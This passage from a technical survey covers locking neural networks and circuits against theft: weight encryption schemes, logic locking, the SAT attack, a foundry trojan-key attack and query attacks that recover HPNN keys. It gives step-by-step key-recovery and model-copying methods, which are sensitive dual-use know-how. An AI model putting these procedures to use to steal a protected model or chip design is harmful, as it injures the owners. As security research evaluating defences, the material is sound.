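The owner picks random weights from one layer and a random challenge for each. The owner then XORs each weight with the response of the machine's physical unclonable function (PUF) to that weight's challenge, and stores the result in place of the weight. A helper file lists the position and challenge of every encrypted weight. When the right machine loads the model, its PUF reproduces the responses and the software restores the weights. A cloned machine's PUF gives different responses, so the restored weights are wrong.

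The researchers posted the paper in March 2026, but their institute, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, had already described the work in *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024).

### Accuracy with the wrong key

All these groups measured how badly the network performs without the right key. HPNN's designers reported a range across several networks and datasets. The Deep-Lock figures are averages over 100 random wrong keys. MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

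| Scheme | Test | Accuracy with the right key | Without the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Several networks and datasets | – | 73 to 80 points lower |
| Deep-Lock | MNIST, 86,166 parameters | 99.22% | 9.67% |
| Deep-Lock | Fashion-MNIST, 180,438 parameters | 90.99% | 10.47% |
| Deep-Lock | CIFAR-10, 1,250,858 parameters | 77.78% | 9.97% |
| Filter and row swaps | AlexNet on ImageNet | – | 17.73 points lower |
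| Filter and row swaps | ResNet18 on ImageNet | – | 31.47 points lower |
| Filter and row swaps | ResNet50 on ImageNet | – | 35.38 points lower |

These tests show that a thief who copies the weights and tries a random key will usually get a bad model. Even this depends on the network. Li and colleagues later found that random wrong keys barely degraded two larger networks locked with HPNN.

The tests give little evidence of how hard the right key is to find. A random 128-bit key almost always has between 47 and 81 bits right, so a hundred random keys are all about half right. An attacker who corrects a key step by step will pass through keys with 100 or 120 correct bits, which random sampling practically never produces. If accuracy rises steadily as more bits are corrected, the attacker can use it to decide which changes to keep. To find out whether it does, a designer would have to start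 from the right key and measure accuracy with one wrong bit, then two, then four and so on.

Dorfmeister and colleagues varied the share of encrypted weights instead. They used four small networks, which recognised digits, clothing, eight spoken commands, and positive or negative film reviews. In each, they encrypted between 5% and 40% of one layer and repeated the test with ten random selections of weights. Accuracy fell markedly at 5%. The film-review network did no better than guessing once 10–20% of the layer was encrypted, and the researchers concluded that encrypting about 20% is generally enough. Changing fewer weights can reduce accuracy more if they are chosen carefully, as Wong and colleagues showed with their 17 flipped signs.

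In these tests, the thief either left the encrypted weights in place or decrypted them with another machine's responses. A better option would be to set them to zero, which would remove the scrambled values and keep the other 80% of the layer. The thief could find these weights because the helper file lists their positions, and under the researchers' threat model the thief has all the information stored with the model.

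Neural networks often tolerate such losses. Goldstein and colleagues used versions of their three networks with more than 59% of the parameters removed, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The comparison is inexact because those removals targeted weights that mattered little, whereas the PUF scheme picks weights at random. Still, a thief who zeroed the listed weights would probably recover much of the accuracy, so the zeroed network's accuracy would be a fairer measure of this scheme than the scrambled network's.

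### Retraining the stolen network

A thief may also have some of the owner's data, or similar data, and can use it to retrain the locked network in what designers call a fine-tuning attack. Alam and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training data. After 100 training iterations, all three Deep-Lock networks were still no more accurate than random guessing. They compared this with HPNN, whose designers had reported that an attacker with the same share of data could reach 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10.

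The HPNN figure for CIFAR-10 is slightly higher than the 77.78% that the Deep-Lock network achieves with the right key. The two groups used different networks, so the figures do not measure exactly how much better one lock resists retraining than the other.

The Deep-Lock test also lacks a baseline of training from random weights. An attacker with 10% of MNIST has 6,000 labelled digits, enough to train a reasonably accurate classifier without any stolen weights. If retraining from the encrypted weights gets stuck at 10% accuracy, the attacker can discard them and start from random ones. The test therefore shows that Deep-Lock's encrypted weights are a bad starting point for training. One likely reason is that scrambling the bits of a decimal weight can make it enormous, and training from such large weights tends to fail.

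The owner needs to know whether the stolen weights give a thief any advantage over training a new model on the same data. Chakraborty's group made a comparison of this kind for HPNN and, according to Li and colleagues, found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computing than training a new model. If that holds generally, HPNN's published weights are of little use to a thief who only retrains them, but the owner is still exposed to a thief who works out the key.

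### Searching for the key

Goldstein and colleagues tried to find their own key. They started from a random 128-bit key, flipped one bit at a time, and measured accuracy on labelled ImageNet pictures. If accuracy rose, they kept the new bit permanently; otherwise, they changed it back. They allowed 1,000 trials for each network.

Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. With the mix of filter and row swaps, the networks finished as much as 8.8 points below their original accuracy. The designers attribute the plateau to overlapping swaps. If one key bit swaps filters 1 and 2 and another swaps filters 2 and 3, the effect of the second bit depends on the first, so a change that helps early in the search may be wrong in the end. The search never revisited accepted bits, so it could not correct such mistakes.

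The designers also ran a genetic algorithm with ten candidate keys in each of 200 generations, which came within four points of AlexNet's original accuracy. They conclude that neither method reveals the key, and that a real attacker would have far fewer labelled pictures. But for someone who wants a working model, losing four points is much better than losing 17.73, as in the earlier test. The search recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy the lock had removed, without finding the key.

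The designers did not tune the genetic algorithm because of the computing time required. Both searches also relied on accuracy alone and did not compare the locked model's outputs with those of a working device, which would give an attacker much more information per picture. Li and colleagues mention that a genetic algorithm described in the NN-Lock paper similarly reached only low accuracy against HPNN. Their own attack, which uses a working device, recovered every key bit in their tests.

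### The cost of decrypting on an FPGA

小俣 implemented NN-Lock on an FPGA, using a two-layer network with 406,528 weights that recognises MNIST digits. The reimplementation was as accurate as the unlocked network with the right key and much less accurate with a wrong one. 小俣 then used the FPGA to measure how much circuitry and time the lock requires.

The circuit can decrypt the weights once, as they enter the chip's internal memory, or leave them encrypted there and decrypt each one just before multiplying it. 小俣 built both versions, with circuits that handle 1 to 16 weights at a time.

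| Design | LUTs, 1 weight at a time | LUTs, 16 at a time | Time per image, 1 at a time | Time per image, 16 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 1,105 | 8,057 | 112 ms | 64 ms |
| Decrypts while loading | 3,073 | 10,757 | 111 ms | 66 ms |
| Decrypts before each use | 3,116 | 10,984 | 133 ms | 79 ms |

Decryption takes about 2,000 to 3,000 LUTs, which nearly triples the LUT count of the smallest design but adds about a third to that of the largest. Decrypting during loading hardly affects speed, while decrypting before each use makes the network about a fifth slower. The smallest designs need fewer LUTs than an $18.50 board provides.

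小俣 recommends the slower version for security. The chip also contains an ordinary processor, and an attacker who took over its operating system could load a new bitstream and read the internal memory, which holds the plain weights in the faster version.

The intended use was driver assistance, where a camera delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds. Even the fastest locked version takes twice that long, as does the network without a lock. 小俣 also did not specify where the device would store the AES key, although anyone who read that key could decrypt everything.

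The other groups report less about overhead. Alam and colleagues timed Deep-Lock in software on a server processor. They found little delay for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a longer delay for CIFAR-10, which they expect parallel hardware to reduce. Dorfmeister and colleagues simulated the PUF in software and did not measure speed. Their helper file takes 12 bytes per encrypted weight. They give its size as 2.3 MiB for the digit network with 20% of the layer encrypted, but 12 bytes for each of about 20,000 weights is only 0.23 MiB.

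### Independent bits and a master key

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. This protects the owner only if the attacker has to guess the whole key at once. If the attacker can test each bit separately, 128 tests are enough.

Each of HPNN's key bits independently changes the sign of a single neuron. An attacker who can isolate that neuron's effect on the output can find its bit without knowing the other bits in the same layer. The attacker's work then grows in proportion to the number of key bits, instead of doubling with each added bit. Goldstein's overlapping swaps link some bits together, which kept a simple search from succeeding, although accuracy still guided it most of the way.

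In the AES key schedule, one wrong bit in the master key makes one byte of the first round key wrong, and the error spreads to more bytes in later round keys. An attacker who tries master keys on a locked network would therefore find it hard to tell when a guess is only one bit off.

But the attacker doesn't have to guess master keys. In NN-Lock as 小俣 describes it, the S-box is public, so anyone with the encrypted weights can reverse its substitution. This leaves each original weight XORed with one of 176 repeating bytes. In the FPGA network, about 2,310 weights share each byte.

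Trained weights usually cluster around zero, and the XOR of zero and a key byte is the key byte. Once an attacker undoes the S-box, the values encrypted with the same key byte should therefore cluster in a pattern that reveals its high-order bits. This attack needs neither a working device nor training data. It would leave the low-order bits uncertain, but errors there change the weights only slightly. It might also fail to distinguish a key byte from its inverse, because flipping every bit of the byte roughly reverses the sign of each weight.

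The key schedule would help the attacker with the rest. Twelve of the 16 bytes in each new round key are the XOR of two earlier bytes, so most combinations of guesses would be inconsistent. The first 16 bytes are the master key, so an attacker who recovered them exactly could derive every later round key. 小俣 examined ways to steal the decrypted weights but left attacks on the key for later work.

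The PUF scheme avoids this repetition because each encrypted weight has its own random challenge. Dorfmeister and colleagues note that XOR encryption is perfectly secret if the key is truly random, never reused and as long as the data. They expect a real PUF to fall somewhat short of perfect secrecy, because its responses are not truly random and may be too short. Still, with few or no repeated bytes, an attacker would have no large groups of weights to compare.

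Some designers state such limits. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a network that needs an input from a secret space of keys. According to its threat model, the scheme offers no cryptographic guarantee that keys cannot be forged. It relies on limiting queries, because an attacker with unlimited queries might be able to estimate the key space. The PUF scheme depends on a stricter limit, since its threat model does not allow the attacker to query the PUF at all. The helper file already lists the challenges to send, and Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could query the PUF on the right machine could decrypt the network.

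## Query attacks on locked logic circuits

In 2012, researchers attacked locked circuits one key bit at a time, with software that chip makers normally use to find manufacturing faults. For each key bit, the software searched for an input that carried the bit's effect to an output, and the working chip's response to that input revealed the bit. Guin and Subramanyan (2019) explain in *Logic Locking* that designers responded by placing key gates so that they mask one another, which prevents any single input from exposing the key bit of either gate in a pair.

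That defence lasted three years, until Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, presented an attack in which each query narrows down the whole key, so the attacker doesn't need to separate the bits. Researchers now call it the SAT attack. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) applied much the same idea to camouflaged chips, which hide the function of some gates from anyone who images them.

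### Two copies of the netlist

SAT is short for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or proving that none exist. A netlist is easy to translate into such a formula because each gate adds a few short conditions. For example, an OR gate with inputs a and b and output d adds three: "a or b or not d", "d or not a", and "d or not b". A solver may need exponential time in the worst case, but Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical problems with millions of variables.

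Let C(X, K, Y) stand for the statement that the locked netlist, given input X and key K, produces output Y. The attack repeats these steps:

1. The solver takes two copies of the netlist, which share an input X but have separate keys K₁ and K₂. It looks for values that make the copies disagree: C(X, K₁, Y₁) ∧ C(X, K₂, Y₂) ∧ (Y₁ ≠ Y₂). An X that does this is a distinguishing input.
2. The attacker applies X to the working chip and records its output, Y.
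3. The attacker adds C(X, K₁, Y) and C(X, K₂, Y) to the formula. From then on, the solver can only propose keys that reproduce the chip's answer.
4. When the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains, the attacker takes any key that fits all the answers.

Once no two remaining candidate keys produce different outputs for any input, all of them are correct, even though the attacker may have tried only a tiny share of the inputs. The chip's own key fits every observed output, so it is always among the candidates, and the others must make the circuit behave the same way. More than one key may be correct. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, mention chained XOR key gates, where two gates on the same wire cancel out whether both key bits are 0 or both are 1.

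Random inputs would not give the attacker this proof. Two keys can agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next one, so the attacker would not know when to stop.

The attack also treats the circuit as having no memory, but real chips have registers. Attackers usually get around this with the scan chain, test wiring that lets them load and read the registers directly. Guin and Subramanyan describe a design that blocks the scan chain's output once the owner has loaded the key.

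### Three key bits by hand

The toy circuit from earlier computes (a AND b) OR c. Suppose its designer adds three XOR key gates: one after the AND gate, one on the wire from c, and one on the output. The locked circuit then computes

y = ((ab ⊕ k₁) ∨ (c ⊕ k₂)) ⊕ k₃

The correct key is 000, and the attacker starts with eight candidates.

The solver might first pick the keys 000 and 100, which give different outputs for the input 0, 0, 0. The chip outputs 0. This rules out 100, along with 001, 010 and 110, which also give 1. Next, the solver might find that 000 and 101 give different outputs for 0, 0, 1. The chip outputs 1, which rules out two more keys. The two remaining keys, 000 and 011, give different outputs for 1, 1, 0.

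| Key k₁k₂k₃ | Output for 0, 0, 0 | Output for 0, 0, 1 | Output for 1, 1, 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Remains |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Removed by query 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Removed by query 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Removed by query 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Removed by query 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Removed by query 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Removed by query 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removed by query 2 |
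| Working chip | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The queries remove four keys, then two, then one. With a single key left, the solver cannot find an input on which two keys disagree, so the attack ends after querying three of the eight possible inputs. If every query halved the candidates like this, a 128-bit key would take 128 queries.

Zhong and Guin found that the number of queries grows roughly in line with key length for most locks, but sometimes falls when the designer adds key gates. One reason is that the answer to one query can reveal several facts about the key. If an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs must be 0, so the attacker learns something about the key bits behind each input. The attacker also finds key bits faster when they affect several outputs.

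### What the attack broke

Subramanyan and colleagues tested their attack on 441 circuits locked with six schemes and recovered a working key for 418 (95%). The originals were standard test circuits with a couple of hundred to several thousand gates. According to *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, the attack worked even when the lock increased chip area by 50%. When the full attack failed, a "partial-break" version could still recover some of the key bits.

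The most resistant circuit was c2670, which has only about 1,200 gates, even though the test set included a circuit for the DES cipher. Guin and Subramanyan trace its resistance to a tree of AND gates whose inputs pass through key gates. The tree outputs 1 for only one input pattern, which the key determines. Each query therefore tests a single candidate key, and an attacker needs about 2^N/2 queries on average for N key bits.

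A circuit can also resist a query attack by making the solver take too long. Zhong and Guin attacked c6288, a 16-bit multiplier with about 2,400 gates. The number of queries still grew in line with key length, but the solver spent most of its time on the last step, proving that no distinguishing input remained. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends that designers report solver time and the number of queries as well as key length. Neural accelerators consist largely of multipliers, and solver time is also why the SAT attack does not scale to whole ReLU networks.

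### Locks that almost never fail

Designers soon built the weakness of c2670's AND tree into locks on purpose. SARLock (2016) compares the circuit's input with the key and flips the output when they match, unless the key is correct. Each wrong key therefore fails on just one input, which is different for each key. With three key bits, the attacker may need seven queries instead of three, and with 32 bits, about 4.3 billion. If each round took a millisecond, that many queries would take about 50 days for a 32-bit key, while a 64-bit key would take about 585 million years.

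This protection has a price, which a short calculation can show. Suppose that every wrong key gives the wrong output on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A random query then removes each wrong key with probability at least ε. After q random queries, the expected number of wrong keys left from a k-bit key is at most

2^k (1 − ε)^q

The expected number of wrong keys that survive q random queries falls below one once q exceeds about 0.69k/ε, where k is the key length in bits and ε is the fraction of inputs that each wrong key corrupts. For a 128-bit key, 355 queries are enough if each wrong key corrupts a quarter of all inputs, but about 380 billion are needed if each corrupts a single input in 2^32. A lock that causes frequent errors therefore cannot force the attacker to make many queries, although it may still slow the solver. *A Cross-Layer Framework for Cost-Effective Intellectual Property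 (IP) Protection* (Koushanfar, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule of thumb, estimating a lock's resistance to the SAT attack as one divided by its error rate.

A wrong key's error rate cannot be arbitrarily low if the locked part has few inputs. Koushanfar and colleagues give the example of AES, whose substitution step works on one byte at a time. A wrong key that changes the step's output must change it for at least one of the 256 possible inputs, so they consider such circuits impossible to protect from the SAT attack. Much of a neural network's hardware has the same problem. An eight-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible inputs, and a neuron that fits in six-input LUTs has 64. An attacker who can reach one of these parts through the scan chain can copy out its truth table, however long the key is.

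### Keys that are nearly right

A thief can run a circuit protected by a lock like SARLock with almost any key, since the output is nearly always correct. Designers therefore combine it with an older lock that causes frequent errors. The older lock is meant to make stolen copies useless, and SARLock is meant to keep the attacker from finding the exact key.

Shen and Zhou (2017) defeated this combination with Double DIP, which uses the solver to find inputs that each rule out at least two wrong keys. An input that triggers a SARLock error rules out only one, so the attack skips those inputs and targets the older lock. AppSAT, another attack from 2017, runs the SAT attack for a while, then tests the current best key on a sample of inputs. If the outputs look right, it stops, even if the solver could still find distinguishing inputs. Either attack may leave a key with a few wrong bits, but the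 circuit then fails so rarely that a thief would hardly notice.

For some of these locks, an attacker can also find an exact key quickly. Anti-SAT splits its key into two halves, A and B. In its simplest form, it flips a wire when the input matches A but not B, so any key with equal halves is correct. If the attacker fixes A at an arbitrary value, the lock can flip the wire on only one input, and querying that input shows that B must equal A. Zhong and Guin show that fixing A reduces an exponential attack to a single input-output pair, whereas fixing B leaves it exponential.

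Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) addresses a simpler attack, in which the attacker finds the lock's circuitry and removes it. The designer makes the circuit give a wrong output for a secret input pattern, then adds a comparator that corrects the output when the input matches the key, so removing the comparator leaves the error in place. For the SFLL-rem version, Koushanfar and colleagues argue that an attacker who makes q queries has a chance of about q/2^k of hitting a secret pattern of k bits.

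An attacker who never hits the pattern still ends up with a circuit that is wrong on only one input in 2^k. Koushanfar and colleagues knew this and added a second lock, which causes frequent errors, to the processor and GPS blocks of their test chip. This brings back the combination of locks that Double DIP and AppSAT were designed to break. Attacks that usually need only the netlist have also broken earlier versions of SFLL. Sirone and Subramanyan demonstrated this on 65 of 80 circuits in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*.

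### Rare errors in a classifier

Suppose a lock on an image classifier makes one input in 2^32 fail under a wrong key. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance that a test set of 10,000 images includes the failing input is about 1 in 430,000. The owner could not tell from the test whether the key was right, and a thief would not need the right key because the classifier would almost always work with a wrong one.

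The lock might instead be on a multiplier that takes two 16-bit numbers, where a wrong key corrupts the product of only one of the 2^32 possible input pairs. A network that does a billion multiplications per image would encounter that pair in roughly one image in five, if all pairs were equally likely. Even in those images, only about one product in a billion would be wrong, and neural networks usually tolerate much larger disturbances. Koushanfar and colleagues mention this tolerance as a reason that a fast, approximate attack may be a greater threat to neural-network chips than a slow, exact one.

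In a real network, some values are much more common than others. Weights cluster around zero, and ReLU neurons often output exactly zero. The damage from a wrong key therefore depends on which values it corrupts, and someone who can choose the key can decide which values those are.

### A foundry that chooses the wrong key

In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, a dishonest foundry uses this choice when it looks for a "trojan key", a wrong key that makes the accelerator misclassify a chosen class.

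The experiments used three simulated locked accelerators. One ran a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the other two ran the convolutional networks ResNet18 and the larger ResNeXt29 on CIFAR-10. In each accelerator, the lock was on the activation circuit of one hardware neuron, which computed a single randomly chosen neuron of the network. A wrong key adds a large error whenever that neuron's value falls in a small range, and the key determines where the range lies.

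To find a trojan key, the researchers treated the key as another weight. They froze the real weights, gave images from a chosen class wrong labels, and used ordinary training to adjust the key until the network misclassified that class. They did this for two randomly selected classes on each accelerator. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Attacked class | Change for that class | Average change for the other nine | Worst of the other nine |
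|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 |
| Fully connected | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 |

On ResNeXt29, the attacked class lost 74 points on average and the other classes lost 1.7. These results did not change when three or five of the network's neurons shared the locked hardware. On the small network, sharing did more damage to the other classes.

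The foundry can make the accelerator misclassify a chosen class, but it has little control over which wrong class the accelerator outputs. Attempts to steer ResNet18 towards a particular class raised the chance of that answer by only 1.15 points on average. The key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is. Making a face-recognition system mistake one person for a particular employee would require more control.

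The trojan key would also be fairly easy to notice for a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so ResNeXt29's overall accuracy falls by eight or nine points. The researchers acknowledge that a trigger as broad as a whole class is not very stealthy, and suggest that later attacks could target rarer features.

The experiments leave two further doubts about how well the attack would work in practice. The simulated locks corrupted a range of neighbouring values, so a lock that corrupts only one value would probably give the foundry less to exploit. The researchers also argue that the foundry doesn't need to know the weights, because it can observe each neuron's inputs and outputs through the scan chain. But they ran the attack in PyTorch, a standard training library, which normally uses the weights of the later layers to calculate how to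 adjust the key. A foundry without those weights would have to estimate their effect from queries.

### What counts as a secure lock

The cycle of locks and attacks lasted so long partly because designers had no agreed definition of security. They usually showed that a new lock resisted the known attacks. In *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the existing definitions and found several unusable.

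A lock can be defined as a randomised procedure that turns a circuit C into a locked circuit L and a key K, such that L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X. SFLL's designers required that every attacker have only a tiny chance of recovering C, for every circuit C. No lock can meet this requirement, because an attacker who ignores the lock and always submits the same circuit will be right whenever that circuit is the locked one.

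Another group's definition compares the attacker with someone who has the working chip but no netlist. If both do equally well, the lock reveals nothing useful. The idea is sensible, but the wording allows the second person to be different for each circuit, and so to know the circuit in advance. As a result, even a "lock" that leaves the circuit unchanged satisfies the definition.

Beerel and colleagues' definition of functional secrecy requires the same query-only attacker to work for every circuit. The definition allows approximate recovery, so the attacker succeeds with a copy that differs from the original circuit C on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Setting ε to zero requires an exact copy. The choice of ε matters a great deal for locks like SARLock, which can make exact recovery slow but leave an almost perfect copy easy to obtain.

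Functional secrecy still lets an attacker learn part of a circuit, possibly the valuable part. Beerel and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, indistinguishability, similar to one Guin and Subramanyan suggested in 2019. The attacker knows two circuits, the designer locks one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. A secure lock keeps the attacker's success rate close to 50%. The two circuits must match in whatever the lock openly reveals, such as their size.

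Ordinary XOR locking reveals much about the original circuit, even to an attacker who doesn't know the key. For example, if the attacker sees an AND gate feeding an OR gate through a key gate, the original was probably (a AND b) OR c rather than (a OR b) AND c.

One construction that does pass is a universal circuit, which can compute any function that a circuit of a given size can compute. The key selects which one, so the foundry learns only the size. The drawback is that a universal circuit has to be larger than the circuit it imitates. Beerel and colleagues prove that any lock smaller than the smallest possible universal circuit must rely on cryptographic assumptions, and they knew of no published lock that did so.

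An FPGA is a practical device similar to a universal circuit, with the bitstream as its key. Some designers have therefore hidden sensitive parts of an ASIC in a small block of FPGA logic. Beerel and colleagues caution that their proof does not cover such designs, because real FPGAs differ from the circuits in their model.

### Learning a circuit from queries alone

No lock can stop an attacker from learning what the working chip's outputs reveal, and how much they reveal depends on the function. If a chip outputs the XOR of some unknown subset of its n inputs, the attacker can find the subset with n queries by setting one input to 1 at a time. If it outputs 1 only for one secret 32-bit input, finding that input may take over four billion queries. However, the attacker can build a circuit that always outputs 0 without making any queries, and it will match the chip on every input except the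 secret one.

For approximate copies, the calculation used for wrong keys also gives a general limit. Suppose the attacker knows that the circuit is one of M possibilities and has the chip's answers to q random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possibility that fits all the answers is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, provided that

q ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If ε and δ are both 1%, an attacker who has the netlist but not the 128-bit key needs about 9,300 random queries, since M = 2^128. Without the netlist, M is the number of possible circuits. A circuit with 5,046 two-input gates, the number in the iPhone chip mentioned earlier, takes roughly 30 bits per gate to describe, or about 151,000 bits. The attacker then needs about 10.5 million queries, which a fast chip could answer in seconds.

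The SAT attack can search for a key because the netlist fixes everything else. Without the netlist, the attacker's main difficulty is finding a circuit that fits the chip's answers, because no known method searches through possible circuits efficiently in general. If secure ciphers exist, no such method is possible, because a chip that contains a cipher and its secret key would look random to anyone who could only query it.

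Many circuits are much easier to learn than a cipher. In *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*, Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) used results from learning theory to show that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can make approximate copying exponentially hard for someone with a working chip. A neural network is an especially promising target for approximate copying because its function was itself learned from examples. A thief who copies it by distillation needs the copy to be accurate only on realistic inputs.

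## Query experiments on locked neural networks

A thief who wants the original network instead of an imitation can query a working device to find its key. In 2024, Li and colleagues used this method to find the key for HPNN, in which each key bit flips the sign of one neuron's pre-activation value. Their attack starts from the published weights and needs a device that returns either logits (raw output scores) or the probabilities computed from them.

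True-or-false formulas handle a ReLU network's real numbers badly, so Li and colleagues used the network's geometry instead of the SAT attack.

### Linear regions and critical points

A linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs for which the same neurons are active (passing their values on) and the rest are inactive (outputting zero). Within a region, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. At the region's border, a neuron switches between active and inactive, and the function changes.

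The example network has two inputs, which may now be fractions, and two hidden neurons. Neuron P computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, as before, and neuron Q computes x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output y is the sum of ReLU(P) and ReLU(Q). The lines P = 0 and Q = 0 divide the input plane into four regions.

| Active neurons | Output y |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 4x₁ − x₂ |
| P only | 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 |
| Q only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

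A critical point of a neuron is an input at which the neuron's pre-activation value is zero. The input (1, 2) is a critical point of P, because 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. With 784 inputs, a neuron's critical points form a 783-dimensional surface instead of a line. In deeper layers, these surfaces bend wherever they cross a border created by an earlier layer.

Reversing a neuron's sign swaps its active and inactive sides but doesn't move the border between them. The published version of P, −3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, is zero at the same inputs as the original, so an attacker can find P's critical points without knowing its key bit. But the key bits of earlier layers determine the values that reach a neuron, so the attacker works from the first hidden layer to the last.

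### Three queries per key bit

To find a critical point, the attacker picks a random straight line through the input space and calculates the neuron's value at points along it. When the value changes sign between two points, the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between them to find where the value is zero. This search runs on the attacker's own copy and uses no queries.

The attacker then looks for a direction that changes the target neuron but no other neuron in its layer. From (1, 2), a step of −0.2 in x₁ and +0.2 in x₂ raises P's published sum from 0 to 1 and leaves Q at 2. The opposite step lowers P's published sum to −1.

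| Input | Published sum for P | Value of Q | y if K = 0 | y if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8, 2.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1.8 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The working device returns 2, 2 and 3, so K is 1. The key bit determines the side on which P is active, and the output changes only on that side.

In a large network, the steps have to be much smaller so that no other neuron switches. The attacker finds the direction by solving linear equations. The change must also reach an output, which requires at least one path of active neurons through the later layers. Most neurons have many such paths. If the three answers are nearly equal, the attacker tries another critical point.

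The reported query counts fit this procedure. On the smallest network, keys of 32, 64 and 128 bits took 156, 252 and 444 queries, which is exactly three per key bit plus 60. The other 60 queries presumably checked the result.

### Layers that widen

A suitable direction exists only if the attacker can change the values of the layer's neurons independently. With two inputs and three neurons, keeping two neurons fixed usually prevents any change to the inputs. The same happens when a layer is wider than an earlier layer, or when many earlier neurons are inactive. In a freshly initialised network, about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for any given input.

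Li and colleagues recovered the remaining bits by training. In their copy of the network, they replaced each unknown sign flip with an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and froze the weights and the key bits they already knew. They then sent random inputs to the device and adjusted the numbers to bring the copy's outputs as close as possible to the device's. After training, a positive number means a key bit of 0 and a negative number means 1. The further the number is from zero, the more confident the attacker can be in the guess.

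One wrong bit would spoil the attack on every later layer, so the attacker checks each layer before moving on. The attacker uses the copy to calculate where a neuron in the next layer should switch, then queries the device at a cluster of inputs around that point. If the recovered bits are right, the point lies on a border where the device's outputs change from one linear formula to another. If a bit is wrong, the real border is almost certainly somewhere else, and a single linear formula fits all the outputs. The layer passes if the attacker finds borders at the predicted points for most of the neurons tested. After the last hidden layer, the attacker compares the copy's outputs with the device's.

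When a layer fails the check, the attacker flips the bits with the lowest confidence one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups, repeating the check after each change. Li (2023) gives an earlier account of the attack in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods* and reports that training left at most three wrong bits in any layer, so the search was short. In the worst case, it would cover all 2^n combinations of the layer's n key bits. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a correct key, assuming that a wrong key never passes the majority check.

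### Twelve locked networks

Li and colleagues tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits. They also tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They spread the key bits evenly over the chosen layers and trained each network with its key. The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, random wrong keys | Key bits recovered by training alone | Queries, full attack |
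|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 156 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 252 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 1,262 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 1,464 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 17,296 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 28,096 |
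| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 122,744 |
| Transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 12,864 |
| Transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 18,912 |
| Transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 95,808 |

The fastest attack took 0.18 seconds and the slowest, on the transformer with 196 bits, just under two hours on one graphics card.

Training on all the layers at once recovered about 55% of the transformer's key bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack's success depended on the layer-by-layer checks, which also took most of the time on the two larger networks. Lengthening the key by half, from 128 to 196 bits, multiplied the number of queries by four or five, which suggests that the search for wrong bits was growing quickly. An owner might have made the search far longer by putting all 196 bits in one wide layer, but the experiments don't cover that case.

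The column for random wrong keys matters more to an owner than the query counts. On ResNet-18, wrong keys lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, and with 64 key bits they had no measurable effect. The lock therefore gave almost no protection against copying, because a thief could have copied the published weights, filled in any key and had a classifier about as good as the original. The attack did find the exact key, and Li and colleagues say this also helps an attacker craft inputs that fool the owner's device.

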